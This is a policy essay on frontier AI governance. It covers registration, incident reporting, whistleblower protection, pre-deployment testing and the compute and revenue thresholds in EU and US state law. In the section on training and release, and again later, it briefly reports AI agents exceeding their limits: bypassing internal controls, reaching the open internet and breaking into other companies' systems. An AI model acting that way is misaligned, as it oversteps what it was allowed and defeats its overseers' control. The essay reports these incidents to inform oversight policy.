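# Registration, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and pre-deployment government access for frontier AI models

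## Frontier models, the four tools and the laws that use them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that build them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, know far more about their models than any public authority does. Governments have four main tools for narrowing this gap: requiring developers to register, requiring them to report incidents, protecting employees who raise concerns, and testing models before release. Since 2023, the European Union, the US federal government and the states of California, New York and Illinois have each put at least one of these tools into law or official policy, and the United Kingdom tests models by agreement with their developers.

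### What a frontier model is

A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets them. A program runs the model over an enormous body of text, code and images and adjusts the weights little by little to improve the outputs. The developer then usually trains the model further, either on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples (fine-tuning) or by giving it tasks and reinforcing whatever behaviour scores well (reinforcement learning). Nobody programs the resulting abilities directly, so even the developer has to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

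*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which are models that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can then serve many different uses. European law calls foundation models general-purpose AI models. The report's examples of frontier models for March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3. Such a list goes out of date within months, so it is a poor basis for a statute.

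Legislators have mostly identified frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second.) California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip performing a million billion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, while 100,000 such chips running without pause would need just under twelve days. Computation is only a proxy for capability, and people dispute how good a proxy it is, but a company can at least estimate it before training begins.

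### From training to release

Before a training run starts, the developer has planned what data to use, how many chips to use and how long to run them. A government that asked for this plan would learn who was about to build a large model and roughly how large, but not what the model would be able to do. California's frontier law, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a company as a frontier developer once it has begun training a model above the threshold, even if it never finishes.

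A developer's own staff are normally the first to use a newly trained model. They test it, write software with it and run experiments with it, often as an agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with access to computers and other tools. This is internal deployment, and people outside the company may know nothing about it. SB 53 defines "deploy" more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, so a model that thousands of employees use every day may count as undeployed. The statute calls this "internal use" and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of its catastrophic risks.

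Events in 2026 showed why the period before release matters. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, report that OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Neither case began with a customer misusing a product, so a government that monitored only customers would have missed both.

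Developers often release a model in steps, giving it to selected partners before the public. California requires a developer to publish a report on a new model before or when deploying it. Giving the model to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment, so testers can start work before the duties that come with release apply. After release, evidence about the model accumulates from use. Meanwhile, the developer goes on training, and a substantially modified version needs a new report. A company may have one model on sale, a stronger one in use among its staff and another in training at the same time, and a government that looks only at releases sees only the oldest of the three.

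### The four tools

Registration is a duty to file information about a developer or a model with a public authority as a condition of operating, so that the authority knows who is building what. The clearest American example is New York's law. Once it takes effect, large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the statement to include the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people, which makes it closer to an entry in a company register than to a safety file.

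Incident reporting requires a developer to tell an authority what has gone wrong. The scope of that duty depends on which events count. California and New York use the term "critical safety incident", and European Union law uses "serious incident". A recurring difficulty is how to treat near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Other American laws already require companies to disclose some failures. Merken and Scarcella note that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding it material to investors, and that all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leak. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing, with no data breach and no loss to investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly.

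Whistleblower protection forbids employers to punish staff who report dangers, and often gives staff a channel for reporting them. It lets a government learn what insiders know, including what management has decided not to report or has not noticed. Bommasani and colleagues recommended it as a source of information beyond what developers disclose. California and Illinois included such protection in their frontier laws, but New York did not. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists ten sections, none of them about employees, so staff there must rely on the state's general labour law.

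Pre-deployment access gives outside evaluators the model, and sometimes records and staff, before release to find out what it can do. Access lets a government produce its own evidence, whereas registration and incident reports consist of the developer's account. In the United States, access has depended on agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements by Anthropic and OpenAI to let a federal standards agency examine their major new models before and after release, and the executive order of June 2026 called for a broader voluntary framework.

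Each tool works better where the others exist. Officials cannot ask for early access to a model they do not know about, and an employee may be the only person willing to disclose an incident the company did not report. The state laws also require developers to inform the public, for example by publishing a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

### Licensing, liability and product standards

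All four tools supply information, but none of them by itself gives a government a veto. Licensing does, because it forbids an activity until an authority approves it. The June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), explicitly says that its section on model testing may not serve as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". New York's disclosure statement is closer to licensing, because operating without one is unlawful. However, the statute sets no safety test for models and does not let officials reject a complete and accurate statement because they think the model is dangerous.

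Liability concerns who pays after harm has occurred. A developer can owe a penalty for failing to report an incident without owing the victims anything, and the New York law expressly creates no private right to sue over violations. Liability and incident reporting overlap in practice because a candid report could become evidence in a lawsuit. One response is a safe harbour, a rule that limits how a report can be used legally against the party that made it. Some proposals before the US Senate would go further and regulate conduct directly. Merken and Scarcella describe a "duty of care" that would require developers to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm.

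Product standards set requirements that a product must meet. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The state frontier laws set no comparable standard for AI models. California requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which makes the company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide most of what it promises.

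These boundaries may move. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that later policy can use. That policy could well include standards or licences, so someone who opposes licensing may have reason to be wary of registration, even when it requires no approval.

### Chronology

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the federal government to require reports from developers of the largest models on their training runs and safety tests. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025.
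- 1 August 2024: The European Union's AI Act entered into force. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show compliance.
- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.
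- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. As Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for examining models with advanced cyber capabilities before release.
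- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the audit and safety-framework duties.
- 4 October 2026: Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press, in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), reported that it would coordinate federal work on AI and answer to the president and the White House chief of staff.

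Over these three years, federal policy moved from compulsory reports to voluntary access, while three states that had no frontier law in 2023 now have binding ones. The state laws closely resemble one another. New York's amendment adopted California's thresholds, and Illinois drew on both statutes, so Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, sees a de facto national standard in the three. That seems right for the broad duties but less so for the details, since New York allows 72 hours for most incident reports and California allows 15 days.

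### The bodies that receive reports and test models

Incident reports in California go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office also receives the confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised annual report on incidents.

New York's law gives the equivalent work to an unnamed office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. In January 2026 Hochul proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported that DIGIT would sit in the same department and enforce the state's AI rules, so it is the obvious candidate for the role.

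In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. It receives reports of serious incidents and can evaluate models itself. The United States divides these functions between state and federal bodies.

The federal testing centre is part of the US Commerce Department and has changed its name twice. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name is in line with an order of 29 September, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces the term "artificial intelligence". The centre evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026),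 has a part in the federal framework for testing them before deployment. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year and says its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has roughly eight times that budget. The institute is part of the government's science and technology department and opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models, sometimes before release, and researches how to evaluate them, but it does not license models or regulate the companies that make them.

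## The argument for giving governments more information, and the objections

The case for the four tools comes down to five claims:

1. Developers know things about the risks of their models that governments do not.
2. Voluntary disclosure leaves out some of what matters.
3. Governments could act on the missing information if they had it.
4. The duties cost less than the harm they help to prevent.
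5. Waiting for better evidence is riskier than starting with modest duties.

Anyone who accepts all five has a reason to support modest duties to inform governments. Justifying a power to block models would take a further argument about how well officials can judge them.

### What developers know

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows something that matters to another, who cannot easily find it out. A frontier developer sees its own test results, the behaviour of its unreleased models and the near misses that never reach the news, while outsiders mostly see the models it releases.

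Bommasani and colleagues give examples from two older industries of companies that publicly cast doubt on risks found in their own research. Tobacco companies' research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet in 1954 they were paying for public statements that stressed how uncertain the science was. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Both industries later faced lawsuits, and the 1998 tobacco settlement committed the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

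Bommasani and colleagues add that AI companies need not share these motives. The comparison is also loose because the tobacco and oil companies had fairly firm findings, whereas AI developers often do not know what their own models can do, since the methods for testing them are new. A sceptic could conclude that developers required to report would mostly report guesses.

Governments also benefit from knowing when a developer is unsure whether a model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. An official responsible for biological security would want to know about that decision and the reasons for it, even though nobody had established the danger. However, Anthropic published the decision voluntarily, and if developers already disclose this much, a legal requirement may add little.

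### What voluntary disclosure leaves out

Companies have commercial reasons both to disclose problems and to withhold them. A company that reports a dangerous capability or an embarrassing failure invites lawsuits, bad press and official attention, which a rival that stays silent avoids. But a good reputation helps a company recruit staff and deal with regulators. For this reason, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) think that publicly scoring companies may improve their practices (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

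A team from SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a supporting quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Some companies also appear to have weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without clearly saying why.

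Stelling and colleagues scored written frameworks, so a company may do more or less than it promises. They also judged a young industry by the standards of industries with decades of practice. Their most useful finding is probably that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best written commitment that any of the twelve companies had already made on each criterion.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from Stanford University, measures how much developers publish. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital-rights group, cites its averages, which rose from 37 of 100 indicators in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Developers did become more open, but some of the gain may have come from asking them for information, since the 2024 scores rest on reports they submitted themselves. Openness also varied by topic. Bommasani and colleagues report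 that the 14 developers in the 2024 index averaged 47% for openness about risks, 31% for what they did to reduce those risks and 15% for the effects of their models after release. Information about a model's risks is less useful to officials if they don't know what precautions the developer has taken.

Many voluntary promises never required companies to publish anything. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores leading companies on the commitments they made in 2023. It uses 30 indicators and relies only on what the companies have published, but notes that just one commitment, on public reporting, obliged them to publish anything. A company could therefore keep a promise privately and still lose marks. The sixteen companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul did promise public transparency. But the text quoted by Belfield (2025),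 in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, makes exceptions where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases, companies should still give the details to trusted bodies, including their home governments.

That clause suggests the best reply to all of these studies, which is that governments may know much more than the public does. But an official who depends on goodwill cannot tell whether a company has nothing to report or is withholding something. Independent incident databases do not supply the missing information either. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) notes that existing databases cover harms from released systems but leave out near misses and anticipated risks.

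However, a legal duty does not guarantee that companies will report incidents, and a vague one can leave them almost as much discretion as a voluntary promise. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and suggests that doubt about the scope of the European duty may partly explain why.

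### Whether governments could use the information

Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments would do a better job of buying AI, writing laws about it and enforcing those laws if they knew more about what developers do. An enforcement office with few staff could use this information to focus on careless companies instead of careful ones. More urgently, if a developer reports that its new model can break into a common type of hospital software, the government can warn hospitals before the model is released. Security agencies may also know which criminal groups or foreign states would want such a model, while private companies usually do not.

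These measures depend on officials being able to understand the information they receive. Filings that nobody can interpret would burden developers without protecting anyone. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that regulating frontier AI well would take deep technical and legal expertise. The federal testing centre's $10 million a year pays for few specialists at the salaries AI companies offer.

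The usual answer is that agencies learn by doing. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on preparing governments for very capable AI, recommend reporting duties partly because they would let officials build skill in collecting and analysing the information securely. This is somewhat circular, because officials need expertise to read the reports that are supposed to build it. Most new agencies face the same problem, and the practical response is to start with a few reports that a small staff can read.

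Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, raises a different doubt in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He accepts that a country can regulate how people use AI at home, but argues that regulating the development of the most capable systems is much harder, because development happens at a global frontier whose structure weakens traditional methods of regulation. Requirements to give governments information face part of this problem. California can demand reports from a company in San Francisco but has far less power over one in Beijing, so its information about the frontier will always be incomplete. That makes the reports less valuable, but a warning about one company's model is useful even if another company's model goes unreported.

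Requiring developers to file safety documents with the state may also give people false reassurance, because they may assume that somebody has checked the documents. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge a version of this risk, noting that people may take the results of pre-release tests as assurances of safety, perhaps wrongly. The danger is greatest where a law compels companies to publish claims but gives nobody the job of checking them.

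### What the duties cost, and who pays

Reliable figures for the cost of the state duties are scarce, but a rough example shows how much the comparison of costs and benefits depends on the size of the catastrophe avoided. Suppose ten companies face the full duties and each needs ten extra staff at $500,000 a year per person. Each company then pays $5 million a year, which is 1% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and the ten together pay $50 million. If the catastrophe would do $1 billion in damage, the lower limit in the state laws, the duties pay for themselves only if they cut its annual probability by at least five percentage points. If it would do $100 billion in damage, a cut of 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000, is enough.

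The staffing guess could be wrong by a factor of ten and still matter less than the size of the worst plausible disaster. Nobody has measured how much reporting to the government lowers the odds of such a disaster.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a way to estimate the first of these unknowns. The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Climate policy offers a precedent on a larger scale. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, the Stern Review for the British government estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of global GDP a year, against long-term losses of 5% to 20% from doing nothing. But climate economists had physical models. An insurer pricing an AI disaster would need to know what AI models can do, and developers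 hold much of that knowledge. A good estimate of the benefits may therefore depend on some of the disclosure it is supposed to justify.

*Radical Optionality* argues that if very powerful AI may arrive soon, virtually anything a government does to improve the odds of a good outcome, even slightly, will be worthwhile. This argument is too broad, because it would justify almost any measure that its supporters believed in, including ones that made matters worse by taking up the time of the few people who understand the risks.

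Direct costs also rise when jurisdictions disagree. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules up to June 2026, finds an emerging but imperfect consensus, with disputes over key definitions and scope. A company that has to classify the same event under several definitions must pay for legal work on each one, even though it is reporting the same information.

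A less obvious objection is that these rules could entrench established companies. A safety team and a legal department are largely fixed expenses, so they burden a small company more than a large one, and an established company may welcome rules that hold back its challengers. Some people are suspicious because Anthropic has asked for transparency rules that it would itself have to follow. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* partly addresses this suspicion by proposing duties for only the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would instead set basic transparency duties for every frontier developer and add outside checks for the larger ones, with the deepest scrutiny for the very largest, according to FAI, a Washington think tank.

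Exempting small companies deals with the fixed costs fairly well, but it does less to prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator. Incumbents have the staff to comment on every draft, and their existing habits easily become the official definition of good practice. CSET listed capture by powerful incumbents among the risks of frontier regulation. Disclosure may help competition, since customers can compare products more easily when companies describe them in similar terms, but the forms could be a poor fit for a challenger with a different approach to safety.

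Sensitive information can also leak. An incident report might describe how to bypass a model's safeguards or reveal a weakness in the computers that hold its weights, and an office that collects such reports from every developer is an obvious target for spies. Governments have a poor record of protecting sensitive data. Bommasani and colleagues mention hacks that exposed the files of millions of people with security clearances. Draft rules from Anthropic would let companies black out trade secrets and anything that would materially compromise public safety or a model's security, if they briefly justify each omission. Redaction keeps these details out of the public version, but it also gives companies back some of the discretion that the duty to disclose was meant to remove. A confidential version for a few cleared officials would keep the information useful, but a leak of that version would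 do more damage.

### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

Someone who accepts everything so far might still prefer to wait for stronger evidence. The California report of June 2025 calls the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma", a phrase from an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may come first, especially if capabilities jump suddenly.

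Singer, Bateman and colleagues restated the dilemma in the Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026, with more emphasis on the danger that early rules become entrenched. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues had placed AI-enabled hacking among the risks with growing but unclear evidence. By late 2026 models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases, which made the argument for waiting much weaker for hacking. The dilemma has changed less for biological weapons or a lasting loss of control.

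Both reports answer it with an approach they call "trust but verify". The government starts with measures that mainly produce evidence. It trusts developers, who hold most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose them with supporting evidence. It then gives public bodies, outside evaluators and whistleblowers the means to check what the developers say. Legislators use the results to decide whether stricter rules are necessary. The approach is attractive because the early measures are useful however the evidence turns out. If the risks prove small, the information collected will help to show that, and the state can repeal a filing duty more easily than it can dismantle a licensing agency.

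There is some historical support for starting early. In 1988 the Morris worm, a student's runaway program, infected 5% to 10% of the computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security years before, and much of the insecure design survived because so much had come to depend on it. Winter and Bullock add that forecasters tend to miss exponential growth. For over a decade, for example, the International Energy Agency predicted that solar power would level off, but the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

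Writers who favour early action naturally pick cases in which delay went badly. If early choices are hard to undo, a badly designed reporting system may also be hard to undo. New York provides weak evidence against that worry. The state rewrote its frontier AI law within months of enacting it, but nobody had yet built an office or a career around the original version.

The harder problem for "trust but verify" is that both the trust and the verification are still weak. Trust depends on frameworks that Stelling and colleagues found too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. On verification, Singer, Bateman and colleagues themselves say that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

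Three contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a direct stake in these policies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California report, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who sat on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports. The report lists their work as complete before they moved, so the moves are not evidence that it was biased, but they do show how small the pool of experts is. People worried about regulatory capture will see the same experts designing the rules, joining the companies that must follow them and staffing the office that administers them, though those worried about a shortage of expertise in government will welcome Chen's move.

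### Too much, or too little

Market-minded writers disagree about these duties. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Financial regulation takes a similar approach, requiring companies to disclose their accounts and leaving investors to judge them. A disclosure rule does not prescribe a safety method, so it does not go out of date when a better method appears.

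People can support disclosure without supporting government approval of models. When some officials in the Trump administration pushed in 2026 for an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objected that AI models are not drugs and that the same process would suit them poorly. Some on the left also fear that disclosure will lead to approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress wants any attempt to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule it.

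Others would rather avoid compulsion altogether. In October 2026 the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, but warns that it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. According to Winter and Bullock, libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer go further and would let the market handle even transformative AI, which leaves little room for compulsory reports. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) is, as its title suggests, similarly hostile to regulation. The weakness in this position is that markets also depend on information, since customers and insurers cannot penalise a developer for a near miss they have not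 heard about.

Other critics think that disclosure does little to solve the problem. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will have to rely on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. It also quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by someone who helped to develop the idea of independent verification organisations, calls the state transparency laws progress but says that the public still depends almost entirely on what developers choose to tell it.

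These critics differ over the remedy. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must supply independent checks itself at first, because no private market for them exists yet. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* sets a higher minimum of outside standards, independent audits and an authority that can block a release that fails them. The five claims cannot support that demand, because it requires a standard that separates safe models from unsafe ones and tests good enough to apply it. Bommasani and colleagues found in 2025 that the methods for evaluating models were still immature and improvised.

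## Which models and companies the rules cover

Governments that want information from frontier developers must first decide which developers count as frontier. The criterion can be the amount of computation used to build a model, the developer's revenue, the abilities the model shows in tests, or an official decision about that particular model. Because capability tests are still immature, legislators have mostly started with computation and used the other criteria to correct for developers it wrongly includes or misses.

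### The legal tests

The EU's strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), lighter duties on documentation and copyright usually start at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text.

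The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. California uses the same wording, which the California Department of Technology reproduces on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

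The revenue test determines which duties a developer has. According to IRMI, an insurance-industry publisher, every frontier developer in New York must publish a basic report when it releases a model. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and file a disclosure statement.

### Estimating training computation

A developer can estimate training computation from two numbers that it chooses in advance:

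C = 6ND

In the formula C = 6ND, C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses on each piece of text), and D is the number of training tokens (the words and parts of words the model learns from). For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more, which gives the six. Training a model with 70 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 x (70 x 10^9) x (15 x 10^12) = 6.3 x 10^24 operations.

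| Active parameters | Training tokens | Computation | EU line (10^25) | State line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 x 10^24 | Under | Under |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 x 10^25 | Over | Under |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 x 10^26 | Over | Over |

Counting only active parameters can change whether a model is covered. The European Commission uses total parameters in the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models instead send each token through a small part of the network. If the trillion-parameter model in the table used only 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take 6 x 10^24 operations, below both thresholds.

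Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 x 10^24 in good faith for a model whose true total was 1.17 x 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

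### What the computation line misses

California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must aim for simple tests that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect the choice of which companies to cover, among other design choices, to shape the state's policy for years.

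Training computation is a simple measure and available early, but outsiders can hardly verify it. Samar Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. The research group Epoch AI estimates the totals that companies do not publish, partly from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 x 10^25, over the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 x 10^24.

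A fixed computation threshold also becomes outdated. The computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and at that pace it grows tenfold in 20 months. Models that were exceptional when legislators set the threshold become ordinary, but the rules still cover them. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation, so the threshold can also miss models that are as capable as those it was meant to cover.

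Distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, is the clearest way to fall below the line without becoming safer. Suppose a company uses its trillion-parameter model, the one in the table, to write a trillion tokens of private examples. It then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, made up of those examples and other text. The Commission's guidelines count the 6.3 x 10^24 operations used to train the small model and about 2 x 10^24 used to generate the examples, but not the 1.2 x 10^26 used to train the large model. The total of 8.3 x 10^24 is under the EU line, even though the small model may have much of the large one's ability. Discarded examples also count. If the large model wrote ten trillion tokens and the company kept only the best trillion, the total would be 2.6 x 10^25, well over the line.

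The state definitions are less specific. They count modifications to "a preceding foundation model", and a new small model is hard to describe as a modification, so the definitions probably wouldn't cover it. New York's original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), addressed this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model if its own computation cost more than $5 million. The amending act, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the article that contained this clause, and the replacement definitions have no equivalent.

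Heavy computation after the original training run is less of a problem because both regimes count it. A developer that spends 8 x 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 x 10^25 on reinforcement learning crosses the state threshold during the second stage. For this reason, the Commission expects developers who start below its threshold to keep a running total of computation.

No regime counts the computation used to run a model after training. Models can often solve harder problems if they reason for longer or produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as a hypothetical, that an ability requiring 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. Running the 70-billion-parameter model over 100 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 x 10^25 operations, more than twice as many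 as its training took, and none of them would count. If the company trained its next model on the resulting private text, the EU would count those operations towards the new model's total. Even the defenders of thresholds whom Ansari reviews want capability tests and monitoring as well.

### Open-weight models that others modify

Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it, so the person who makes it more dangerous may have no connection with the developer. Publishing the weights does not exempt the developer from the EU's systemic-risk duties, and New York counts it as deployment. This leaves the question of what duties apply to the person who modifies the model.

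People who modify a model usually take on none of a provider's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the model trained with 1.2 x 10^26 operations, the threshold is 4 x 10^25. A group that removed its safeguards with a fine-tuning run of 10^22 operations would have used one 12,000th of the original computation. The rule spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes, but computation is a particularly poor measure of danger here, because undoing a safeguard can take much less computation than building the ability it restrains.

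New York defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. This wording may leave a gap when companies build on one another's work. If one company trains an open-weight model with 7 x 10^25 operations and another adds 4 x 10^25, the finished model has taken 1.1 x 10^26. But neither company has passed the threshold itself, so on a natural reading the model has no frontier developer. In the EU, the second company would become a provider because it used more than a third of the original computation.

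Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that computation thresholds cannot account for AI agents, and that autonomy, tool use and the setting in which people use a model are better signs of risk. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Such models are usually trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Matias and Zhang's criteria would catch these uses, but a developer could not apply them before training because they mostly describe what people do with a model after release.

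### Revenue and the start-up with little of it

Revenue is easier to verify than computation, since companies already keep accounts and many have them audited. It also identifies companies that can afford a compliance department. However, a revenue threshold can miss a laboratory that buys chips with investors' money long before it sells anything.

A start-up that has raised $5 billion and trained a model with 1.2 x 10^26 operations, but earned almost nothing, is a frontier developer in California and New York. It must issue the basic report on release and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but its revenue is too low for it to need a safety framework. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* raises the possibility that major investors count as affiliates, which would add their revenue to the start-up's. New York's definition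 makes that unlikely for most investors, because an affiliate must control the company, be controlled by it or share an owner that controls both. Even a very large minority stake would not normally give an investor control.

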